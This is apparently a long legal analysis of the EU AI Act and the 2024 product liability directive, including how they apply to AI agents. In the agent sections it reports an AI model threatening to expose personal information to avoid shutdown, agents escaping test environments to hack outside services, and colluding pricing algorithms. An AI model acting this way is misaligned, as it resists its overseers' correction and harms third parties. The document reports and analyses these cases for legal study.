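These are all real advantages, but only the first depends on treating AI as a product. Laws on activities can also refer to technical standards, and a licensing law can list the activities that need a licence. The argument that suitable authorities already existed is also weaker for recruitment, education and credit scoring than for lifts and toys, because no product inspectors worked in those fields and the Commission was setting up a new system modelled on product safety.

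### Can a product check protect fundamental rights?

Most academic criticism of the Act concerns this extension from physical safety to fundamental rights. In *The EU AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit argue that the Act combines product safety law and fundamental rights law, which do not fit together easily. An inspector can measure how much weight a lift will carry before its cable breaks, but no similar test can show whether a program respects human dignity. Reasonable people also disagree about how much unequal treatment between groups is acceptable. The Commission's cost tables, attached to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's opinion, describe the benefit of avoiding rights violations as impossible to calculate.

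The best reply is that the law can protect dignity without measuring it directly, by dealing with the common causes of violations, such as poor data or a lack of human oversight. Suppose a company trains recruitment software mostly on men's CVs, and the software then undervalues women's experience. Every employer that buys it will have the same problem. Correcting the data once, before sale, is far more efficient than waiting for rejected applicants to sue hundreds of employers, especially since most applicants will never find out why they were rejected.

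This reply works for flaws in the design but not for harm that depends on how people use a system. The same software may do little damage if a recruiter reads every application and a great deal if the employer automatically rejects the bottom 80 per cent. The European Commission recognised in its own White Paper that risks to fundamental rights "are context dependent". Kaminski and Selbst similarly criticise the Act for treating AI systems "as products rather than bureaucratic processes". When a welfare office uses software to decide whom to investigate for fraud, the claimant wants to know who made the decision, on what grounds, and how to challenge it, and a check on the software before sale does not provide this information.

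Lilian Edwards, a specialist in internet law, raised both problems while the Act was still a draft. In *Regulating AI in Europe* (2022), she argued that AI is a system that passes between many parties and affects people differently in each setting, not a product or a one-off service. She also objected that the proposal gave almost no role to the people affected. The Commission could answer that these people already had rights under other laws. A rejected job applicant can use data protection law to challenge certain fully automated decisions, and anti-discrimination law to sue the employer.

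The legislators accepted part of this criticism. The final Act requires public bodies and some private companies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems, a duty that the Commission had rejected in 2021 as unnecessary. It also lets people complain to a market surveillance authority and gives them a right to an explanation of some decisions. But the authority only has to take a complaint into account, and the Act gives nobody a right to compensation. Kaminski and Selbst conclude that the Act offers no individual right of redress, because the institutions that enforce it supervise products on a market and do not hear cases about rights.

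Another objection was that private bodies would write the standards. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the proposal would leave important value judgments to standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. They also noted that anyone outside the company would rarely check a high-risk system before sale. Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton" because hard law surrounds softer technical standards.

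The Commission argued in its defence that standards are voluntary, that the essential requirements remain in the law, and that inspectors can act after the sale. The first point is not very convincing. A company that ignores a standard gives up the presumption of conformity and has to show in some other way that its data are good enough, so most companies will probably follow the standard. But somebody has to decide what "good enough" means, and a law that set every threshold itself would soon be out of date. The objection is therefore stronger against standards that settle political questions, such as how large a difference in error rates between ethnic groups is tolerable, than against those on cybersecurity or record-keeping.

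Defenders of the Act also point out that the European Commission can add high-risk uses to the Act's annexes, the binding lists at the end of the text, without a new law, provided that the uses fall within areas the legislators have already named. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had asked how a changing list could give companies legal certainty, and the Commission promised an impact assessment, public consultation and a transition period before each change. Adding uses to a list does not help when a new technology has no particular use, and such a technology emerged while Parliament and national governments were still negotiating.

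### General-purpose models

The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models, which can write, translate, program and do many other tasks. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it was clear that the most important AI systems might lack the kind of intended purpose that product law relies on. For example, an employer can ask a language model to rank applicants even though the model is not recruitment software.

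The national governments first tried to fit general-purpose systems into the existing structure. Their joint position of December 2022 would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to those that could serve a high-risk use. Parliament's position of June 2023 instead placed separate duties on the models' developers. In the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct. The compromise of December 2023 added a chapter with two levels of duties, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

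All providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. They must also prepare technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, but the Act exempts free and open-source models from these two duties unless they pose "systemic risk". This category is for the most capable models, and the law presumes that a model belongs in it if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, whatever its purpose. Providers of these models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

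Kaminski and Selbst describe the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models as a departure from the product safety framework. Models need no conformity assessment or CE mark. The Commission's AI Office, rather than national product inspectors, supervises providers directly. It also organised the drafting of a code of practice, which the Commission approved in August 2025. Much of this resembles the regulation of an activity, since the duties concern how a company manages risk over time. But the rules keep some of the product framing, because they apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, and the Commission can order those companies to withdraw or recall it.

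### The postponement of 2026

The duties for high-risk systems were supposed to apply from August 2026 for uses on the list, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. This timetable depended on standards, and in 2021 the European Commission assumed that many of them could be ready within three to four years, in time for companies to prepare.

The standards organisations fell behind that schedule. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties, and in 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

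Standards are voluntary, so in principle the law could have taken effect without them. The delay suggests that companies and authorities did not think they could apply the essential requirements without standards. Requirements such as sufficiently representative data or an appropriate level of accuracy mean little to an engineer until someone specifies a method and a number. Relying on standards was supposed to keep the law up to date, but it also delayed the law. Licensing would not necessarily have been faster, because an authority needs criteria for granting a licence, and those could have taken just as long to write.

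As a result, the AI Act is taking effect in an unusual order for a product safety law. Its bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Neither depends on a conformity assessment. Recruitment software, which the Commission had already called high-risk in the White Paper, can stay on sale without a conformity assessment until December 2027.

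## The AI Act applied to AI agents

The AI Act does not define AI agents, which came into wide use only after the Commission proposed it, but its definition of an AI system covers them. Under Article 3(1), an AI system runs on a machine, has "varying levels of autonomy" by design, may show "adaptiveness after deployment", and works out from its input how to produce outputs that serve "explicit or implicit objectives". *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that provide agents, concludes that an agent meets every element of this definition. The European Commission's FAQ answer *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* also treats the existing definitions as sufficient.

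The AI Act's definition of an AI system mentions goals, learning after release and action without a human decision, but the duties in the rest of the Act refer to these features much less often.

| Word in the definition | Duties that take it into account | Rules that use something else |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Technical documentation must state what the system optimises for | Classification and testing depend on the provider's intended purpose |
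| Adaptiveness | Providers must guard against biased outputs feeding back into a learning system; planned changes need no new assessment | Classification depends on intended purpose |
| Autonomy | Human oversight must suit the level of autonomy; a model's autonomy can help to class it as a systemic risk | Classification depends on intended purpose |

Most of the demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems, and none of these three words determines which systems are high-risk. A program that ranks job applicants the same way every day will be subject to all of them once they take effect in December 2027. An agent that buys a company's supplies, learns from each deal and negotiates on its own may be subject to few duties beyond telling people they are dealing with AI.

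### An agent without a single purpose

The intended purpose of a system is the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A system is high-risk if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice, or as a safety component of certain regulated products. According to the Act's preamble, a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. For example, recruitment software may be intended to rank applicants, while its objective is to predict whom past managers would have hired.

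A general agent widens the difference considerably. Suppose a small firm subscribes to an agent for office work, and a manager tells it to fill a vacancy in accounts. The agent collects 200 applications, ranks them and rejects most. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, but the provider never advertised it and the manager never asked for it.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) says it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk category simply by stating a harmless purpose. The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, open for consultation until 23 July 2026, would largely prevent this. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including contracts and instructions. A disclaimer in the terms of service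 does not help if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

This strict default answers much of the objection that providers could avoid the law by how they define a system's purpose. But it also gives them a reason to write thorough exclusions, which shift the duties to their customers. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then supply documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. The small firm could therefore become the legal provider of a recruitment system without the information it needs to assess it. If the agent decided on its own to rank the applicants, it is unclear whether anyone changed the purpose at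 all.

Systems with a single use can also be hard to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues cite *AI Act* (2023), in which appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in business, studied 106 AI use cases. Experts classified 18 per cent of the systems as high-risk and 42 per cent as low-risk, but could not conclusively classify the remaining nearly 40 per cent. The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been from 18 to 58 per cent.

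That figure is weak evidence about agents. The sample was ordinary business systems, and the researchers worked from drafts of the Act, before legislators had settled an exemption for some systems in the listed areas. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* adds that most of the systems came from industry, that the data are skewed towards Germany, and that some systems were harder to classify because details were missing.

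Gardhouse and colleagues give more useful examples. A company's agent for on-the-job training may or may not count as a system for vocational training institutions. A legal agent that analyses leases could become high-risk when a client uses it in litigation, because it may then be doing something close to evaluating evidence for a court. Its provider would have to know about the lawsuit to know which rules apply.

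### Learning and substantial modification

An AI system can change after it is assessed before sale, so Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same customer keeps using the system. Under Article 3(23), a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Recital 128 traces the concept to existing product law and gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

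If the law applied this rule strictly to a system that keeps learning, the provider might have to repeat the assessment every week. Article 43(4) therefore exempts changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start and described in the technical documentation. The provider of an insulin system, for instance, could specify that the software will adjust its estimate of each patient's sensitivity from daily readings, within limits that the provider has tested. Adjustments within those limits need no new assessment. The exemption would not apply if the software began to recommend doses for children but the provider had tested it only on adults. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, notes that it is still unclear how this rule fits with the separate law on medical devices.

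The exemption works for a system that learns in a few known ways, but an agent can change in many more. It may store notes on earlier tasks, receive new tools or gain access to another database while the underlying model stays the same. A provider can plan for an agent to remember customers' preferences, but it can hardly list every strategy the agent will develop from them. The definition also leaves open whether an accumulating memory is a "change to an AI system". If it is not, an agent's behaviour could move far from what the provider assessed without triggering a new check.

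Nannini and colleagues call this movement runtime behavioural drift. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its drift is untraceable. A provider that cannot tell how its agent has changed cannot show that it planned those changes.

This conclusion is harsh on providers but not obviously a fault in the law. Under a product framing, a maker that cannot show that its product is safe should not sell it, and we would not expect an exception for a car whose brakes changed in ways the manufacturer could not follow. The rule has two other weaknesses: it applies only to high-risk systems, and many important changes come from the deployer, who decides which tools and accounts to connect. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, so it matters whether connecting an agent to the company bank account counts as a substantial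 modification. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned Commission guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain.

### Overseeing actions that nobody approved

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop it in a safe state. The Act does not generally require a person to approve every step, so Article 14 does not rule out agents.

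Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that anyone can exercise this control in practice. Agents can work faster than people can read, and several may work together. For an automatic kill switch, someone must specify the danger signs beforehand, which is difficult when an agent meets new situations. Reversal requires a safe state to return to, but an agent cannot take back a payment to a fraudster or a confidential file sent to a competitor. Close supervision also removes much of the reason for using an agent.

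A more promising approach is to limit what the agent can do. Nannini and colleagues treat minimising the agent's privileges, with limits enforced outside the generative model, as one of the main cybersecurity tasks for agents. For example, ordinary payment software could refuse any transfer above €200 until an employee approves it, whatever the agent decides. The employee then reviews a few risky actions instead of following thousands of harmless ones, which is much closer to what a person can manage. However, this limit would not catch an agent that wrongly approved a thousand refunds of €20.

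The deployer controls most of these settings. Gardhouse and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they argue that the Act obliges providers to design oversight measures but does not oblige deployers to carry them out. The provider's instructions must describe the measures, and deployers must follow those instructions and assign competent people to oversight. But the deployer's duties are much lighter than the provider's, and they depend heavily on what the provider chooses to write in the instructions.

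Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after the sale and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. Their duty to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights law, depends on a causal link between the system and the harm. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this link can be hard to establish for an agent. If an agent orders the wrong drug for a clinic, the cause may be the model, an outdated catalogue on a supplier's website, or the permissions that the clinic set, and different companies will hold the records.

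The Act softens this requirement by accepting a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, so a provider cannot withhold a report merely because the exact cause is uncertain. It normally has at most 15 days to report after it learns of the incident. A harder problem is that the provider may never learn of it, or may not recognise a long series of small actions as an incident. Even when the provider of a high-risk system investigates, the Act does not specifically require it to report its findings.

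### The vending machine and the "artifact-centric" critique

Gardhouse and colleagues begin their case against the Act with an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, which put its model Claude in charge of a small office vending machine. Claude had to choose stock, set prices, manage inventory and make a profit, but the machine had lost money by the end of the month. Claude found suppliers for speciality drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. At one point it offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When told it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

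Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models, better tools and a second agent acting as "CEO", and the results in its own offices improved substantially. The same system then ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the experiment shows why "artifact-centric" governance suits agents badly. Their term describes law that regulates separate technical objects, here models and systems, on the assumption that someone can identify an object's risks, attribute them to particular companies and reduce them through technical measures. An agent's risks also depend on where it works, which tools it can reach and what it has permission to do. The same product did well among Anthropic's staff but badly among journalists.

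The example has limits as a criticism of the AI Act. Running a vending machine is not a high-risk use, and a law on safety and fundamental rights has little reason to protect a company from an agent that runs its shop badly. The second failure was also partly foreseeable, because Anthropic already knew from the first experiment that customers would exploit the agent. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a competent assessment would have included some hostile customers.

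Gardhouse and colleagues' critique is more persuasive on what an assessment measures. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently. An assessor can test image recognition software on pictures whose contents are known, but there is no list of correct answers for an agent that allocates limited housing aid. Robustness fits agents better because it concerns behaviour under changing conditions, but Article 15 mainly addresses technical faults and suggests remedies such as backup systems. In another Anthropic experiment, set in a simulated company, Claude learned from emails that managers planned to shut it down. It then threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. A backup system would not have helped, because no component had broken.

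Some harm also arises from interactions between products. Adaptive pricing algorithms at German petrol stations have been found to collude, raising margins. Each retailer could have tested its own algorithm and found nothing wrong. The Act's duty to analyse interactions with other AI systems might catch such a pattern in a high-risk system, but one provider will rarely have its competitors' data. The Act also leaves a gap for the makers of tools that agents use. They often count as providers of neither a model nor a system, and the Act relies mainly on contracts to make them cooperate.

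Nannini and colleagues accept that agents strain the Act, but they offer providers a practical way to start applying it, which is to make an exhaustive inventory of what an agent does: its external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For example, a customer service agent that answers questions and issues refunds mainly has to meet transparency and data protection rules, but it can be high-risk if it is used in decisions on credit or insurance. The inventory also shows which other EU laws apply, such as those on cybersecurity and online platforms.

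This method includes much of the agent's environment in the assessment. This suggests that a product law can account for context if the provider describes the product broadly enough. The method works best when the agent has a fixed set of tools. The possible actions of an agent that can write and run its own code can't be fully listed, so the case for supervising it during use is much stronger. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to keep track of how deployed agents behave. They also look to contract, tort and financial law, which already govern many of the settings where agents work.

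### Reaching agents through their models

Defenders of the Act can reply that this debate should focus on the chapter on general-purpose models, since most agents run on them. The duties that chapter places on providers of the most capable models do not depend on an intended purpose. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when it decides whether the model belongs in this group.

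The code of practice for these providers requires them to test models together with the tools an agent would use. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. If a risk is unacceptable, they must restrict the model or withhold it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the 24 signatories, but Meta has refused to sign.

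Gardhouse and colleagues call the duties on models the Act's most significant response to unreliable agents. But they complain that the code lets providers choose "appropriate" measures and lists safeguards for agents without requiring them. They also think the code works better against a single harmful request than against an agent that slowly adopts a bad strategy. These duties don't cover agents built on less capable models.

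The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists powers to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendments also put the AI Office in charge of supervising an agent when one company makes both the agent and the model. It is more doubtful that the office has enough staff to do this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. The experts who led the drafting of the code had wanted 100 in the safety unit.

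There is still little official guidance on agents. Nannini and colleagues found none from the AI Office as of early 2026. The Commission later updated its answer on agents, as the law firm ECIJA reported in May in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026). Under that answer, agents must respect the bans on harmful manipulation, and transparency rules apply if they deal with people, but the Commission calls its thinking "only preliminary". The answer does not cover when an agent's learning becomes a substantial modification or how much human oversight an agent needs.

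The AI Office's first major challenge concerns agents that caused harm during testing. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information after it found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

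Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar interviewed for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), calls the Act "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing on the market. The Act exempts research and testing done before a system is placed on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, a definition that fits an escape poorly.

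The Commission maintains that the duties on advanced models last from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. Article 55, which sets these duties, gives this view some support because it covers risks that stem from a model's development. The Commission seems to have already applied this view. According to Soares, it acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report required under the Act after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

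If the narrower reading is right, an agent can break into another company's computers before the main European law on AI applies to it. A law on the activity of developing AI would avoid this, because it would regulate running the test. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

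## Europe's strict liability for software and the withdrawn fault rules

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies but gives injured people no right to compensation. On 28 September 2022, the European Commission proposed two separate directives on compensation, in place of the operator liability that Parliament had requested. The first, which became law in 2024, replaced the 1985 product liability directive and explicitly extended strict liability to software. It covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. The second, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who have to prove fault, including in claims against businesses that merely use AI. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.

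### Software as a product

The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) settles the old dispute over whether software is a product by counting it as one, however customers access it. It treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A digital service, such as the live traffic data in a navigation system, counts as a component if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer controls it.

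Information is still not a product under the directive, so the newspaper in the horseradish case would win again. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for the software's defects.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as many AI companies are, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Retailers and some online marketplaces become liable if they cannot name a responsible company or their own supplier within a month.

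### Defects and learning after release

The directive keeps the 1985 test of expected safety and adds that a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires. A translation program is not defective merely because it produces clumsy sentences. Courts consider the product's design and instructions, though a warning does not make a dangerous product safe. They also consider any reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration.

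This test is harder to apply to a system that is usually right. Suppose an insulin program makes fewer dosing errors than doctors but still injures one patient in 100,000. The directive leaves open whether the public can expect the program to match a careful doctor, the best rival program or some higher standard. A better product on the market does not by itself make this one defective. Courts will probably have to ask whether a safer design was possible, which brings back some of the questions of negligence law. Even so, the maker cannot escape liability by showing that it was careful.

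Under Article 7, courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to learn after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after the sale, courts judge the product's safety as of the moment that control ended.

Article 11 still allows manufacturers to argue that a defect probably arose after the sale. But they cannot use this defence if the defect results from software, a related service, missing safety updates or a substantial modification, and that cause was within their control. A manufacturer has control if it made or approved the change, or if it can send updates. Manufacturers of almost all AI systems that run in the cloud therefore have control.

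A company that sells a learning device it cannot update may keep the defence. The victim's best reply is that the device was defective from the start because it could learn something dangerous. The preamble supports this reply, but no court has yet ruled on it. It is also unclear when a company's control ends if it stops supporting a product, because it may still be able to send updates even though the directive does not oblige it to.

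An AI system's learning can also affect how long a victim has to sue. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after a product goes on the market, but a substantial modification starts a new period, even if it results from continuous learning. Where product safety law has its own test of what is substantial, the directive uses that test. If the provider of a high-risk system planned for the learning under the AI Act, the learning therefore triggers neither a new conformity assessment nor a new ten-year period, but the provider remains liable for any defects the learning causes.

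The rules on control help less when customers connect AI agents to other companies' tools. A manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. If a customer connects an agent to a faulty tool, the agent's maker may therefore not be liable for the tool. The maker can still be liable for the agent itself, because the test of defectiveness includes the foreseeable effects of other products.

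### Which losses count, and who has to prove what

Under the directive, people but not companies can claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. Pure economic loss (money lost without any of these kinds of damage), discrimination and invasions of privacy do not create liability by themselves.

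The exclusion of pure economic loss matters a lot for agents, because an agent that pays bills or trades shares is more likely to lose someone's money than to injure them. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French AI news site ActuIA, notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money. It cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its agent causes.

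The stronger reason for excluding purely financial losses from the directive is that contract law already deals with many of them, though this helps customers only if their contracts don't put the loss on them. Another reason is that a single mistake in a popular financial program could cost millions of people money at once, and no insurer could easily estimate the total. But the same is true of a defect that wipes millions of hard drives, which the directive covers.

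Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and causation, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union made this easier in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The preamble's example is an exploding glass bottle, as in the Coca-Cola case.
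- Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if damage of that kind is typical of the defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. The presumption based on safety rules will also be less useful at first, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until those requirements apply, claimants will have to rely on other safety laws, such as those on machinery or medical devices.

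### A claim over a heating controller

Suppose a family in Munich buys a new heating controller in January 2027. It runs their electric heaters, learns from how they adjust the temperature and receives updates from its maker. A year later, having learned to warm the living room before they come home, it leaves a heater at full power for a whole day. The heat ruins their furniture and corrupts files on a storage drive.

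| Loss | Amount | Can the family recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture for private use | €9,000 | Yes, as damage to property |
| Recovering family photos and videos | €800 | Yes, as damage to private data |
| Rebuilding the accounts of a parent's business | €500 | No, because these are work data |
| A new controller | €250 | No, because it is the defective product itself |
| Wasted electricity | €150 | No, because it is pure economic loss |

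The family has lost €10,700 and can claim €9,800, assuming German law values the furniture at the full €9,000. If the family had a free backup of the photos, it could not claim the €800 either. Any compensation for the distress of permanently losing the pictures would depend on national law.

A heater that runs all day in an empty room has obviously malfunctioned, so the court would presume a defect. Scorched furniture is typical of overheating, so the court would also presume that the defect caused the damage. The family might never need to find out how the controller learned. The maker could try to show that something else caused the damage, such as an electrical fault in the building.

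The maker could not defend itself by showing that the controller worked properly when it was sold, because the defect came from software that the maker could still update. Its other possible defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the maker controlled the product. The success of this defence may depend on how the court describes the defect. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the exact pattern the controller learned, but any competent engineer could have noticed that it had no fixed limit on heating time.

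The family's own conduct can reduce the award. If they had ignored an update that would have prevented the damage, and the court put a quarter of the blame on them, they would receive €7,350. A hacker's involvement would not reduce the maker's liability if a security flaw had made the controller defective. The maker also could not limit its liability in the terms of sale.

### The proposal to ease fault claims

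The AI Liability Directive was meant for claims that do not depend on a defective product. Suppose an employer ignores an instruction to have someone review every application its software rejects. A rejected applicant may be able to prove this carelessness but not that it caused the rejection. Under Article 4 of the proposal, the court would have presumed the causal link once the applicant proved the other parts of the claim, though the employer could have rebutted that presumption. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, even before the applicant sued.

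In Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the legal scholar Cristina Frattone describes the proposal as an important initiative with severe loopholes. The proposal left the definition of fault to national law. For AI that was not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only when causation was excessively difficult to prove. The preamble also suggested that the directive would not cover harm caused by a human assessment when AI had only supplied information or a recommendation.

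That last limit could have excluded many of the people the proposal was supposed to help. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives AI discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim the proposal would have simplified. But a recruiter often makes the final decision after looking at a score. Frattone thinks courts could have solved this by treating a decision as made by the AI system if the score had substantially shaped it.

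*AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's history of the proposal, summarises a September 2024 study that Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, wrote for Parliament's research service. Hacker recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software, and considered combining strict liability with fault. He also preferred a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, to a directive, which each state has to write into its own law.

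The 2024 product directive addresses part of this criticism by covering all commercial software, so a victim does not have to show that a program counts as AI or is high-risk. The EU did not follow Hacker's advice on the legal form, and after the withdrawal it had no common fault rules to combine with strict liability.

Sandra Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, objected that both liability proposals concentrated on material harm and neglected bias, false information from generative AI, and financial losses from faulty AI products. She was working from the version of the product directive that Parliament approved in March 2024, which became law with the exclusions she criticised. The directive does cover psychological harm and lost data, but that addresses only a small part of her objection.

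Her objection is strongest for financial loss. Victims of discrimination and data protection breaches can already claim compensation under other EU laws, although they may struggle to get the evidence. Someone who loses €20,000 because an agent misread an invoice may have only a contract that excludes liability for the agent's mistakes.

### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission announced the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive in its work programme of 11 February 2025. It gave the reason as "No foreseeable agreement", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, and promised to assess whether to make another proposal or try a different approach. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen also argued that the directive would have produced fragmented national rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation,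 AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). In October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela put more of the responsibility on national governments, describing "a big reluctance by the Council" (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

Virkkunen's argument is a good reason to prefer a regulation, as Hacker did, but a weak reason to have no law, because withdrawing the proposal left national fault rules as different as before. The lack of agreement was also only a prediction. According to the European Parliament, its Legal Affairs Committee expected a first draft in June 2025 and a full Parliament vote in February 2026. Poland, which chaired the Council in early 2025, had shown interest in continuing.

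The prediction was still plausible. Parliament's Internal Market Committee rejected the proposal by 32 votes to 15 in May 2025, as Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”* reports. Business had also lobbied against it. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU asked for its withdrawal in a January 2025 paper, according to Mondaq's *Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*. US Vice-President JD Vance criticised European AI rules at a summit in Paris just before the announcement. Frattone thinks American opposition may have influenced the Commission but that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

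Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, worried in July 2024 that it overlapped with the new product liability rules but believed there were enough "loopholes" to go ahead with it, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. After the Commission's announcement, civil society groups protested in an open letter. The Commission formally withdrew the text in October 2025, and on 3 December the Legal Affairs Committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

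### The gap for services and users

The 2024 directive does not cover services as such, or businesses that merely use someone else's software. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that claims against these service providers and businesses depend on contracts and national fault rules. For example, a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer, but is still liable for mistakes in the letters under the existing rules (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

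A business that builds its own system, however, may be strictly liable for it. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and its rules also apply to products that a business puts into service without selling them. A hospital that wrote its own insulin program could therefore be strictly liable if the program injured a patient, while a hospital that bought the same program would be liable for the same injury only under national law. The patient may not know who wrote the program.

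The dispute returned to the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens asked the Commission to revive the fault directive, and that the centre-right Swedish member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was enough. Soares adds that Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, had recently argued in an interview that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims.

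The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak contrasted AI with an exploding phone charger, for which "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". The contrast is not quite right, because the new product rules treat an AI system that burns down a house in the same way as the charger. Her case was stronger for liability that covers testing and development. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during a test, the product directive would not have helped even if it had already applied, because it compensates only natural persons and lets a company avoid liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

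### National laws at the deadline

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the product directive into national law. The law firm Reed Smith's late-summer survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

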